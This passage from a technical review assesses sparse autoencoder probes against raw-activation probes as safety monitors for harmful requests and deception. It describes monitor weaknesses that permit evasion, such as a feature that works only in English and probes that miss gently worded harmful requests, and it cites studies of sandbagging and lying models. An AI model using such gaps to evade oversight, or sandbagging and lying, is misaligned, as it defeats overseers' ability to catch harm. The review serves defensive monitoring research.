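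The setup slightly favored the raw probes in one respect and the SAE probes in another. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the raw probes did best there, but they also used test scores to choose k and the SAEs.

Scores rose with k, the number of features the probe uses, on almost every task, and SAEs with more active features per token gave better probes. Dictionary size hardly mattered. A short list of features and a sparse code make this kind of monitor readable, but both lowered accuracy.

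A replication on Llama-3.1-8B, with a single SAE from a different public collection, gave the same overall result. Unlike with Gemma, however, SAE probes did clearly better on a few tasks.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Dense probes do well on plentiful, balanced data, so Kantamneni and colleagues made the data worse in three ways. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. In the flipped-label tests, they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe because the validation labels were also corrupted and therefore unreliable for choosing a method.

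SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, even though the procedure picked them on up to 40 tasks in some conditions. For the smallest training sets, these picks are weak evidence that the SAE probe was better, because many methods had perfect validation scores and ties went to the SAE probe.

This result counts against the argument that sparse probes should be less prone to fitting noise. A likely reason is that the dense probes were trained with a penalty on large weights, with its strength tuned on validation data. This penalty also limited how much noise they could fit in a small sample. Sparsity's theoretical advantage is over a dense probe trained without regularization, which a competent developer would not use.

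The results on unbalanced data matter most for monitoring because harmful requests are rare. Even the 5% in the most extreme setting is far above the share of harmful requests that most services receive.

### A feature that only works in English

Eight further tests evaluated the probes on text that differed from their training data. Three translated the test prompts, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two used existing harder versions of a grammar task and a reasoning task. Each had 300 test examples. Logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than the SAE probe, which used a single SAE with about 131,000 features.

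The SAE probes may have done badly on the new text because they relied on shortcuts, or because they relied on sensible features that stopped working there. To find out which, Kantamneni and colleagues trained eight-feature probes on three tasks where the SAE probes had done badly. One language model labelled the features, and another (OpenAI's o1) ranked them by how relevant their labels were to the task, with instructions to put likely shortcuts last. The group then removed features from the bottom of the ranking. If shortcuts were the problem, this should improve the probes' performance on the shifted data.

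Cutting the list from eight features to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. The paper is inconsistent about the third task, recognising politicians. The main text says that AUROC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning, but concludes from this that the task needs all eight features. The appendix and the caption of its graph both say that pruning failed on this task, so the 0.077 was almost certainly a decrease.

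Even the two improvements were small compared with the drop in performance caused by the shift. The best "living room" feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English test sentences and 0.64 on French ones. The table shows five of the eight features from that task. Its English figures come from validation data, so they differ slightly from the 0.99 test figure.

| What the label describes | Rank by relevance | AUROC in English | AUROC in French |
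|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations and times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Parts of a house, such as the basement | 4 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The engineering feature did very well in English but slightly worse than chance in French, so it looks like a shortcut and removing it makes sense. But the laboratory feature, which o1 ranked last, had the highest French score of all eight. Kantamneni and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suggest that its label may be poor or that the French test set has some quirk.

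When "living room" was translated into 15 other languages, the top feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one. The feature therefore detected an English expression, and its label was too broad. Labelling texts that are mostly in English would not reveal this mistake.

This is a serious problem for the idea that people can fix a monitor by reading its features. A reviewer looking for shortcuts would have kept this feature as the most sensible one on the list. Unlike a shortcut, it has no suspicious name, so its narrow range becomes apparent only when someone tests it on the new kind of text. In a safety monitor, an attacker could avoid a "dangerous pathogen" feature with the same flaw by writing in French.

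Labels failed in other ways too. One feature labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" distinguished places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989.

### The pooling dispute

Bricken and colleagues had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion about translated text. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, then tested them on prompts in languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The classifier on SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, and the one on raw activations had 0.90. On synthetic prompts in general, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, but raw activations did slightly better on a set of prompts that the researchers called "human". They presented all of this work as preliminary.

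Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on data that included extra biology text, an advantage that public SAEs lack. They also took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling, rather than reading only the last token. They reported that features outperformed raw activations on the synthetic data because of max-pooling. For a fair comparison, they max-pooled the raw activations too.

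That sounds fair, but max-pooling suits features much better than it suits raw activations. A feature's value is meant to show how strongly one concept is present, so its maximum shows whether the concept appeared anywhere. One entry of a raw activation vector usually has no such meaning, because the model stores concepts as combinations of entries. Suppose activations have only two entries, and a concept is present in a token when h₁ − h₂ is large:

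| | First token | Second token | Highest h₁ − h₂ | Max-pooled activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) |
| Prompt B | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 2) |

The concept appears in prompt A but not in prompt B. An SAE feature with the value max(0, h₁ − h₂) pools to 2 for A and 0 for B. The pooled raw activations are identical, so no probe on them can distinguish the prompts, even though the per-token raw activations contain enough information to do so.

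Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a better raw baseline, an attention-pooled probe. It learns a vector v that scores each token and a vector q that decides how much each token counts:

score = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t), with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

The weights a_t add up to 1, and tokens that match q get most of the weight. With q and v both equal to (1, −1), prompt A scores about 1.93 and prompt B scores 0. This probe needs only one more vector of weights than a simple linear probe.

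In a repeat of the comparison on randomly selected tasks, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the raw last-token baseline on 2.2% of tasks. Max-pooled SAE probes beat the same baseline on 19.6%. When either last-token or pooled probes could be used for both SAE features and raw activations, with attention pooling available for raw activations, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

The percentages are based on few tasks. The paper reports 60 tasks, but its table lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Five of these tasks show how the result depends on the baseline. The SAE figures below are from the SAE with more active features per token, of the two tested.

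| Task | Raw, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Raw, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Practical physical reasoning | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Sentences that neither imply nor contradict each other | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

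Max-pooled SAE features beat the last-token raw probe on the first three tasks, two of them by more than 0.06. They beat the better of the two raw probes on only one, by 0.002. Most of the apparent benefit of SAE features on these tasks came from using the whole text, which a raw probe can also do. Max-pooling made the SAE probes worse on the last two tasks, which depend on how the parts of a text fit together.

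Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether features scored higher than raw activations (0.96 against 0.90) because they handle translated text better or because max-pooling hurt the raw-activation classifier. The result does show that feature probes can work across languages, at least with an SAE trained on extra text about the subject.

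### Asking the model first

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) confirmed the benefit of pooling on a much larger model, a version of GPT-4o, using an SAE with 512,000 features. They tested probes for detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat raw-activation probes on the last token. Max-pooling made the raw-activation probes worse, as the example above would suggest.

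They also tried to strengthen the raw probe by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence. They then ran the model on the longer text and trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information in one place. These prompted probes needed the least training data, and with plenty of data they were about as good as SAE probes. Combining the two methods brought no substantial further gain.

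The evidence on distribution shift was mixed. Tillman and Mossing tested harassment and violence probes under two shifts: from English to other languages, and between single messages and conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes did worse on the new kind of text than raw last-token probes that were equally accurate on text like their training data. Prompted probes did at least as well as the raw probes in all four.

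Prompting requires the model to process the passage again with the question attached, which loses part of the computational saving that makes activation monitors attractive. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend SAE probes when computing power is limited at the time of use. However, they did not test an attention-pooled raw probe, a low-compute alternative that removed most of the SAE advantage in the work of Kantamneni and colleagues.

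The standard SAE probe used 1,000 features, far fewer than 512,000 but still too many for a person to check a decision by reading their labels. With the largest training set, ten features were enough for competitive results on harassment, so a readable probe may be possible for some categories.

### On and off features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) also reported a favorable result for SAE features converted to binary values. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, they summed each feature's values over all the tokens of a text, then recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression took the binary values for the whole dictionary as input. The tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages.

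F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positive cases caught. In the tests on multilingual toxicity, the on/off features had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, raw probes 0.80 to 0.85, and short lists of selected features 0.75 to 0.80. But the raw probes read only the last token, while the SAE features covered the whole text. As in the pooling dispute, the experiment can't separate the benefit of the features from the benefit of reading more text.

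The features also lost accuracy across languages. When Gallifant and colleagues trained on English and tested on other languages, F1 was 15–20% lower than when they trained on the target language. In a comparison across layers and languages, the full set of features reached the highest scores, but short lists scored higher on average and varied less.

These on/off values are the closest thing in SAE research to the hard concepts of a CBM. Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold of 1 to max-pooled features and found that the SAE probes performed worse than with the original values, as one would expect from discarding the magnitudes.

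The two procedures differ enough that both results could be right. Kantamneni and colleagues used 128 features, so losing the magnitudes removed much of the information available to the probe. Gallifant and colleagues used tens of thousands, and that many features can make up for coarse values, but a set that large is no longer much of a bottleneck.

Adding up values before applying the threshold also tends to switch on more features in longer texts. A feature that reaches 0.6 each time a topic comes up is off after one mention and on after two. The pattern of active features can therefore carry information about length, which none of the labels describe. Neither group measured leakage, so the accuracy figures don't show whether on/off values made the features match their names more closely.

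### What the reconstruction leaves out

SAE probes might also do worse than raw-activation probes because they can't use what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues tested this by training a separate classifier on the reconstruction error alone and giving its prediction to the feature classifier as an extra input. This closed the gap in cases where the feature classifier had done worse than one trained on raw activations.

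More surprisingly, the classifier trained on the SAE's error alone did about as well as those trained on features and on raw activations. If the SAE had separated the meaningful content from the rest, its error should have contained little about biological weapons. Bricken and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the sparsity penalty in their SAE makes feature values too small, leaving a remnant of every feature in the error. A monitor could use the error to regain the lost accuracy, but its decisions would then depend on a large input that is not broken into named features.

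The usual measure of reconstruction quality can hide such losses. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector are extremely large on certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) shows that these "massive activations" can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, so an SAE can get a high score even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

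If w is that direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04% of the total unexplained, but they left 33% of everything else unexplained. The true error was about 890 times larger than it appeared.

Massive activations also made features less reproducible. Several features can combine in many ways to form one dominant direction, and each training run produced a different combination. In affected models such as GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Monitor developers normally rank features by how well they separate the labels instead, so the problem may not be as bad for monitors.

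The paper's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction by up to 34%.

This does not explain why SAE probes perform worse than raw-activation probes. On four ordinary text classification tasks, the average accuracy of probes with 20 features from the repaired SAEs was within one percentage point of that of probes on the standard SAEs in every model. The public SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, were also barely affected. Their error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% larger than their reported error.

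### Newer designs

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes built on later designs performed slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. The 2026 benchmarks give a more current answer, though interpreting them requires some care about what each one compares.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so errors in human labels can't affect the result. Linear probes trained directly on these activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. The gap between probes and SAEs therefore appears even without label errors, although these probes had two million perfectly labeled examples, which no safety team has.

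*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) introduced a design that did better on real models. It transforms the activations before looking for features and uses the same direction to detect and reconstruct each feature. On 36 classification tasks from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, its features beat those of the other SAEs compared. On the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, the improvement was marginal, and in one comparison an older design did better.

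Noroozi and colleagues compared SAE probes with a "dense" probe that could use only as many entries of the activation vector as the SAE probe could use features, at most 32. Single entries mean little on their own, so this probe is much weaker than an ordinary dense probe, which combines thousands of them. The comparison shows that features work better than raw entries when a probe can use only a few inputs, which is useful to know if a monitor has to be readable. But it doesn't measure how much accuracy a probe loses under that limit, so it doesn't establish their claim that newer SAEs have answered the earlier objections to SAE probes.

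Small differences in scores between sparse autoencoder designs are hard to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested how much the SAEBench metrics vary when repeated and whether they track the ground truth on synthetic data. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing based on the tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

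*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts kept their random starting values. On probes with five features, the partly random versions scored only 3–8% lower. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. Similarly, random directions did nearly as well as named ones in some post-hoc CBMs.

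The gap between SAE probes and good raw probes may have narrowed a little since 2025, but these benchmarks don't show that it has closed. Whether better SAEs could close it depends on why it exists. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the idea of sparse features is sound but that current SAEs implement it poorly.

Their argument starts from a weakness of raw linear probes. If a model packs a million concepts into its activations and uses 100 at a time, a method that exploits this sparsity needs about 920 dimensions to recover them. A linear method needs about 20,000, far more than the 4,096 that a typical model has. A linear probe can still work on text where concepts occur in familiar combinations, but fail when the combinations are new.

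An SAE should be able to help, since its encoder is nonlinear, but that encoder computes all the feature values in one quick step that it learned from its training data. The older method of sparse coding instead solves a small optimisation problem for every input:

minimise ½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here W is the dictionary of directions, z is the list of feature values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data containing some pairs of concepts, then tested them on a pair that had never occurred together in training. The SAEs failed. Sparse coding with the true dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly, but sparse coding with the SAE's learned dictionary still performed worse. The main problem was therefore the learned directions, many of which pointed the wrong way, and a better encoder alone would not fix it.

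The results on real activations were more modest. Sparse coding with its own learned dictionary was the only method that learned its features without labels and still beat the raw probe on Pythia-70M, a very small model. It also beat a standard SAE on all eight datasets tested with Gemma-2-2B. These tests did not include new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts the largest benefit. Sparse coding would also make a monitor slower because it solves an optimisation problem for every token, and its learned dictionaries got worse as the number of concepts grew.

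## Tests of safety monitors under distribution shift

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse-feature probes cope better with distribution shift than dense ones. The probes had the realistic task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, where the test prompts contained jailbreaks that were absent from training. The researchers chose this task partly because they thought SAEs would have an edge, but the raw-activation probe performed better.

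### Harmful intent with unseen jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, two public collections. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to harmful requests and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless by asking the model to do something innocent with the text, such as counting its words.

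| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that only look harmful, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and one machine-generated string of characters | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; skip the harmful item in a list of instructions | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
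| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

Another 1,014 examples from the training sources served as an in-distribution test. When a jailbreak or rewrite came in several strengths, the weaker version went into the training set.

The raw probe, a linear classifier on layer 20, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training sources and 0.999 on the new data. A sparse probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Sparse probes with five or more features came close to the raw probe, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training data. Smith and colleagues had predicted that sparse probes would generalize better than the raw probe, but the sparse probes did distinctly worse on the new sources and jailbreaks, where the raw probe's performance barely dropped.

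The two ways of choosing features, by difference in means and by penalised regression, gave similar results. Max-pooling was only slightly better than reading one token at the end of the user's turn, probably because the model gathers information about harm there. So the choice of pooling probably doesn't explain this result, although it mattered a lot in the work of Bricken and colleagues.

The SAEs' training data was a more likely explanation for the gap to the raw probe. The public SAEs were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, with no model replies. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on real chat data and also fine-tuned the public ones on it. Both helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Several variations made no clear difference, including adding the probe's prompts to the SAEs' training data.

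The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs because the raw probe also benefited from them. Before training any of these probes, the team used SAE features to find differences in format between HarmBench and Alpaca, then removed those differences. Otherwise, the raw probe would presumably have learned to rely on them. A team without SAEs might have missed the differences and trained a worse raw probe, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems with simpler methods.

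### Lost information or badly chosen features

A sparse-feature probe can fail on new data because the SAE dropped information the probe needed, or because the probe uses the wrong features from a dictionary that contains the right ones. To distinguish these causes, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ. This probe can draw on everything the features jointly preserve without having to choose among them. The table shows how far its AUROC fell below that of the raw probe.

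| SAE | Training data | Test data from the same sources | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar sources, a probe on the reconstruction did practically as well as one on the raw activations. On new sources, the raw probe had an AUROC of 0.999 and the reconstruction probe about 0.95, which means they misranked about one in 1,000 and one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, respectively. Bad feature selection cannot have caused this gap, because no features were selected.

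Fine-tuning reduced this loss by only a fifth, but it closed about half the gap for sparse probes. Most of its benefit therefore probably came from packing the relevant information into fewer features rather than from recovering information that the original SAE had dropped.

Smith and colleagues conclude that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. That is the most likely explanation, but the test doesn't rule out another. The probe was trained on data where the reconstruction lost almost nothing, so it may have learned a direction that works only on that data, while ĥ still contained a better one. Training a second probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would have shown whether the information was still there, but they do not report doing this.

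They offer four explanations for the failure of sparse probes:

- "Harmful intent", as these datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help.
- It may be a simple combination of concepts that the SAE has not learned cleanly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so the probe has to approximate them with the features it has.
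- Shortcuts may have features that are just as clean as those of the true signal.

The reconstruction test suggests that missing directions are at least part of the explanation. It provides little evidence about unclean features, because a linear probe on ĥ can recombine them. A short list of features could get near-perfect scores on familiar data by using shortcuts, so those scores don't show that harmful intent is a simple combination of features. The team had already removed the shortcuts it noticed, so any that remained must have been less obvious. Smith and colleagues guess that several of the explanations are true. Because of this study and negative results from other groups, they decided to put less work into improving SAEs.

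It would also help to test features chosen using labels from the new data. If a short list of them worked well, the dictionary must have contained suitable features all along.

### Answerability

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a different target: whether probes on Gemma 2 can detect if a question is answerable from the information available. They trained the probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. The test data included similar passages (IDK), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), equations in which a variable might be undefined, and questions about the age of a named person who might or might not be a celebrity.

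On SQuAD itself, the best single features were about 80% accurate and the raw probe about 90%. Results on the other datasets were mixed. At layer 31, several features and the raw probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the raw probe on IDK, and a few did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the raw probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. Scores were generally lower at layer 20. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it was no better than using the best single feature.

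Heindrich and colleagues then searched layer 20 for features that worked on the other datasets. They found good ones for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but training on SQuAD had not selected them. They conclude that good features exist but the standard way of finding them fails.

That may overrate the SAE. Its dictionary has 131,000 features, so a search that uses a dataset's own labels is likely to find one that fits that dataset. A feature that activates on famous names could classify the celebrity questions correctly, even if it is unrelated to whether a passage contains an answer. "Answerability" may be several properties that share a name, which is a version of the first explanation Smith and colleagues give.

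The raw probes also varied a lot, and training data mattered for both methods. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, transfer mostly got much worse. They point out that BoolQ's unanswerable questions all came from pairing a passage with a question from a similar example, so the dataset covers only one kind of unanswerable question.

### Deception

A deception monitor depends on transfer more than most monitors do, because its builders have to train it on staged lies and then use it to detect real ones. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found raw probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

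A more recent comparison found that probes on raw activations and probes on SAE features performed roughly equally well. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained both kinds of probe on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, using Gemma-2-27B and a public SAE, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The last column gives a rough ceiling, from a probe trained on half of each test set using the raw activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

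| What the model lies about | Raw activations | SAE features | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user (for example, that it is human) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

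These are AUROCs for logistic regression. A tie at this level is weak evidence about which representation is better, because neither probe was much use outside the first row. In the last row both were worse than chance, so they tended to give a false denial of hazardous knowledge a *higher* honesty score than a truthful answer. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication and a denial under safety pressure in opposite ways along the direction the probes learned. On another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the raw logistic probe's AUROC for these denials was 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer.

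The SAE probes here used all 131,072 features in the dictionary, so the experiment tests for information loss but doesn't test a short, readable list of features. The SAE features did slightly worse. For lies about hazardous knowledge, all seven probe types that Moustafa and colleagues tried scored 0.02 to 0.06 lower on SAE features. They ran no significance tests.

### Choosing components by their meaning

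When a raw probe transfers badly, the activations may still contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026) showed this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on lies told in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other situations. In two, the model acted as a trader who had used inside information. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm an earlier lie about this, and 0.706 when the model chose whether to report the truth. The third situation was sandbagging, in which the model deliberately did badly on some tasks, and the probe's AUROC was 0.606.

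Yoo and Skapars then ran the check missing from the DeepMind reconstruction test. They reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and trained new probes on the *test* situations using only those components. The new probes scored about 0.94 and 0.95 on the two insider-trading tests and 0.87 on sandbagging. The reduced activations therefore still contained the relevant information, but the original probe had learned a direction that didn't generalise.

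Yoo and Skapars next looked for better directions. Using labels from the test situations, they found sets of 8 to 15 components that transferred well, even though the probe's weights still came from the role-playing data. A real monitor would have no such labels, so they also tried choosing components by meaning. They gave GPT-5-mini, a language model, the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. It described the contrast and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs.

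| Test | All activations | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

This counts in favor of readable bottlenecks. Having fewer inputs does not explain the improvement, because the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both tests. One retained component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, a distinction that could plausibly apply to many kinds of lie. Components ranked by their weight in the original probe transferred only about as well as the full activations. Smith and colleagues had chosen features similarly, by how well they separated the training data.

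The evidence is still thin because it comes from one model and one training set with only 231 usable examples, and it concerns principal components rather than SAE features. The descriptions also missed some useful components. Label-based selection chose five components for more than one test, and GPT-5-mini rated two of them 3 out of 10. Kantamneni and colleagues had less success with a similar idea on SAE features, partly because the feature that looked most relevant worked only in English. Selection by description is limited by the quality of the descriptions, which come from the training distribution.

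*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selected SAE features for steering, using only attacks that put a request inside a wrapper. Steering with these features also worked against attacks that rewrite the request, and on unseen attack types it beat the strongest dense steering method in every model tested. This is only indirect evidence about monitors, because a direction that steers a model well may detect poorly, and vice versa.

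### Changing how the SAE learns

Another option is to repair the SAE's dictionary of features. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) traces poor transfer to the way SAEs use as few features as possible. If two properties usually occur together, an SAE can represent both with one specialised feature and leave the general one inactive, which is called feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S might shrink to cover only short words that start with S. In a safety monitor, a "dangerous pathogen" feature could fail to activate on a pathogen that has a feature of its own.

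The proposed remedy is to randomly replace 30% of the words or word pieces in the SAE's training text with "..." before the text enters the language model. This breaks up common combinations, so merging properties that often occur together lowers the SAE's loss by less. The loss function stays the same.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested the method on the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. The average score rose by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but raw-activation probes still did better on both models. The SAEs had only 4,096 features each, and these results are for the sparsest setting, with about 20 features active at a time. At that setting, the score on ordinary probing tasks fell slightly for Gemma, from 74.5 to 74.2, and rose for Pythia, from 73.5 to 75.6. The method may well help, but it does not yet justify choosing SAE features over raw activations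 when building a monitor.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

SAEs may be more useful for detecting that an input is unlike the training data than for classifying it. A monitor could then pass such inputs to a slower, more thorough system.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, propose an "energy score" for this purpose:

F = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

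The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, its median on the SAE's training data. The second adds up the values z_i of the active features, weighting each by how rare the feature is, where p_i is the share of training examples on which feature i fires. A feature that fires on half of them has a weight of zero, and one that fires on 1% has a weight of about 4.6. The score is high when the SAE reconstructs an input badly or needs unusual features to do so.

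In a small model trained only on clean children's stories, putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features. Suresh and colleagues found that typos also activated more features in Llama 3.1 8B and lowered its accuracy on a general-knowledge test. They also report that a score based on the SAE's whole dictionary and its reconstruction error marks successful jailbreaks as unfamiliar. The score works whether or not anyone can interpret the features, so it is a use for SAEs but doesn't support the case for an interpretable bottleneck.

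*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to detect when an image classifier is given unfamiliar kinds of images. The method compares an image's features with the average features of the class that the classifier predicts, then averages the similarity over several layers. Its mean AUROC was 0.924 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. On an older type of network, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.896 and 0.893. Some of the advantage came from using several layers, which also improved one of the competing methods when it used raw activations.

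In a side result, Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model label the features, then asked it whether the labels of the most active features fitted each of 400 images. The labels fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, and the difference was larger in later layers. If text features behave the same way, a monitor's explanations will be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where reviewers most need them.

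An unfamiliarity score also can't replace a harm classifier, because many unusual requests are harmless and harmful requests can be written in ordinary, polite English.

### Requests the model would answer

Such polite requests are a serious weakness of current monitors. Karne (2026) argues in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that a monitor helps only when it catches a request the model would otherwise answer. Standard tests give equal credit for catching requests the model would have refused anyway.

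Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared three versions of each, worded indirectly, directly and bluntly, with the same aim. Two people who checked a sample of 100 agreed that the aim was unchanged in at least 97. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. It refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them in a softer wording. For 297 of these, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

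The table gives results for the indirect wording. Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The first four monitors are language models that read the text of the request, and the other three read Gemma's activations.

| Monitor | AUROC | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
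| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The linear probe has a good AUROC of 0.91, but it misses about four in five of the requests that matter most. The probes fail because they depend on how the model itself represents the request. Karne measured how far each request moved the activations in a "harmful" direction. Softer wording reduced this shift, and the shift was much smaller for requests that Gemma answered than for those it refused. When the model doesn't represent a request as harmful, it tends to answer, and a probe on its activations tends not to flag the request.

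This also bears on the 0.999 from the DeepMind study, in which Smith and colleagues mostly added jailbreaks to bluntly worded harmful requests. Karne cites earlier work by Zhao and colleagues in which jailbreak wrappers suppressed refusal but often left the model's harm reading high. Such prompts would be fairly easy for a raw probe to detect. The DeepMind result shows that raw probes beat sparse ones on that kind of shift, but it doesn't show that either would catch a gently worded harmful request.

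None of the 13 monitor configurations that Karne tested reads SAE features, so how well a sparse-feature monitor would do is unknown. There is reason to expect the same weakness, because the features come from the same activations, and if the harmful training prompts are mostly blunt, feature selection will favor features that respond to bluntness. But a feature for a topic, such as dangerous pathogens, might depend less on tone than an overall impression of harm does. Testing this would require little more than running a sparse-feature probe on Karne's published requests.

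Such a test should also record which requests each monitor misses. A sparse-feature monitor that is less accurate overall could still be worth adding if it caught requests that other monitors missed. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors in the table, flagging a request if either monitor did. When each pair was limited to flagging 1% of ordinary prompts, the same limit as for a single monitor, no pair missed fewer of the 344 requests than the best single monitor.

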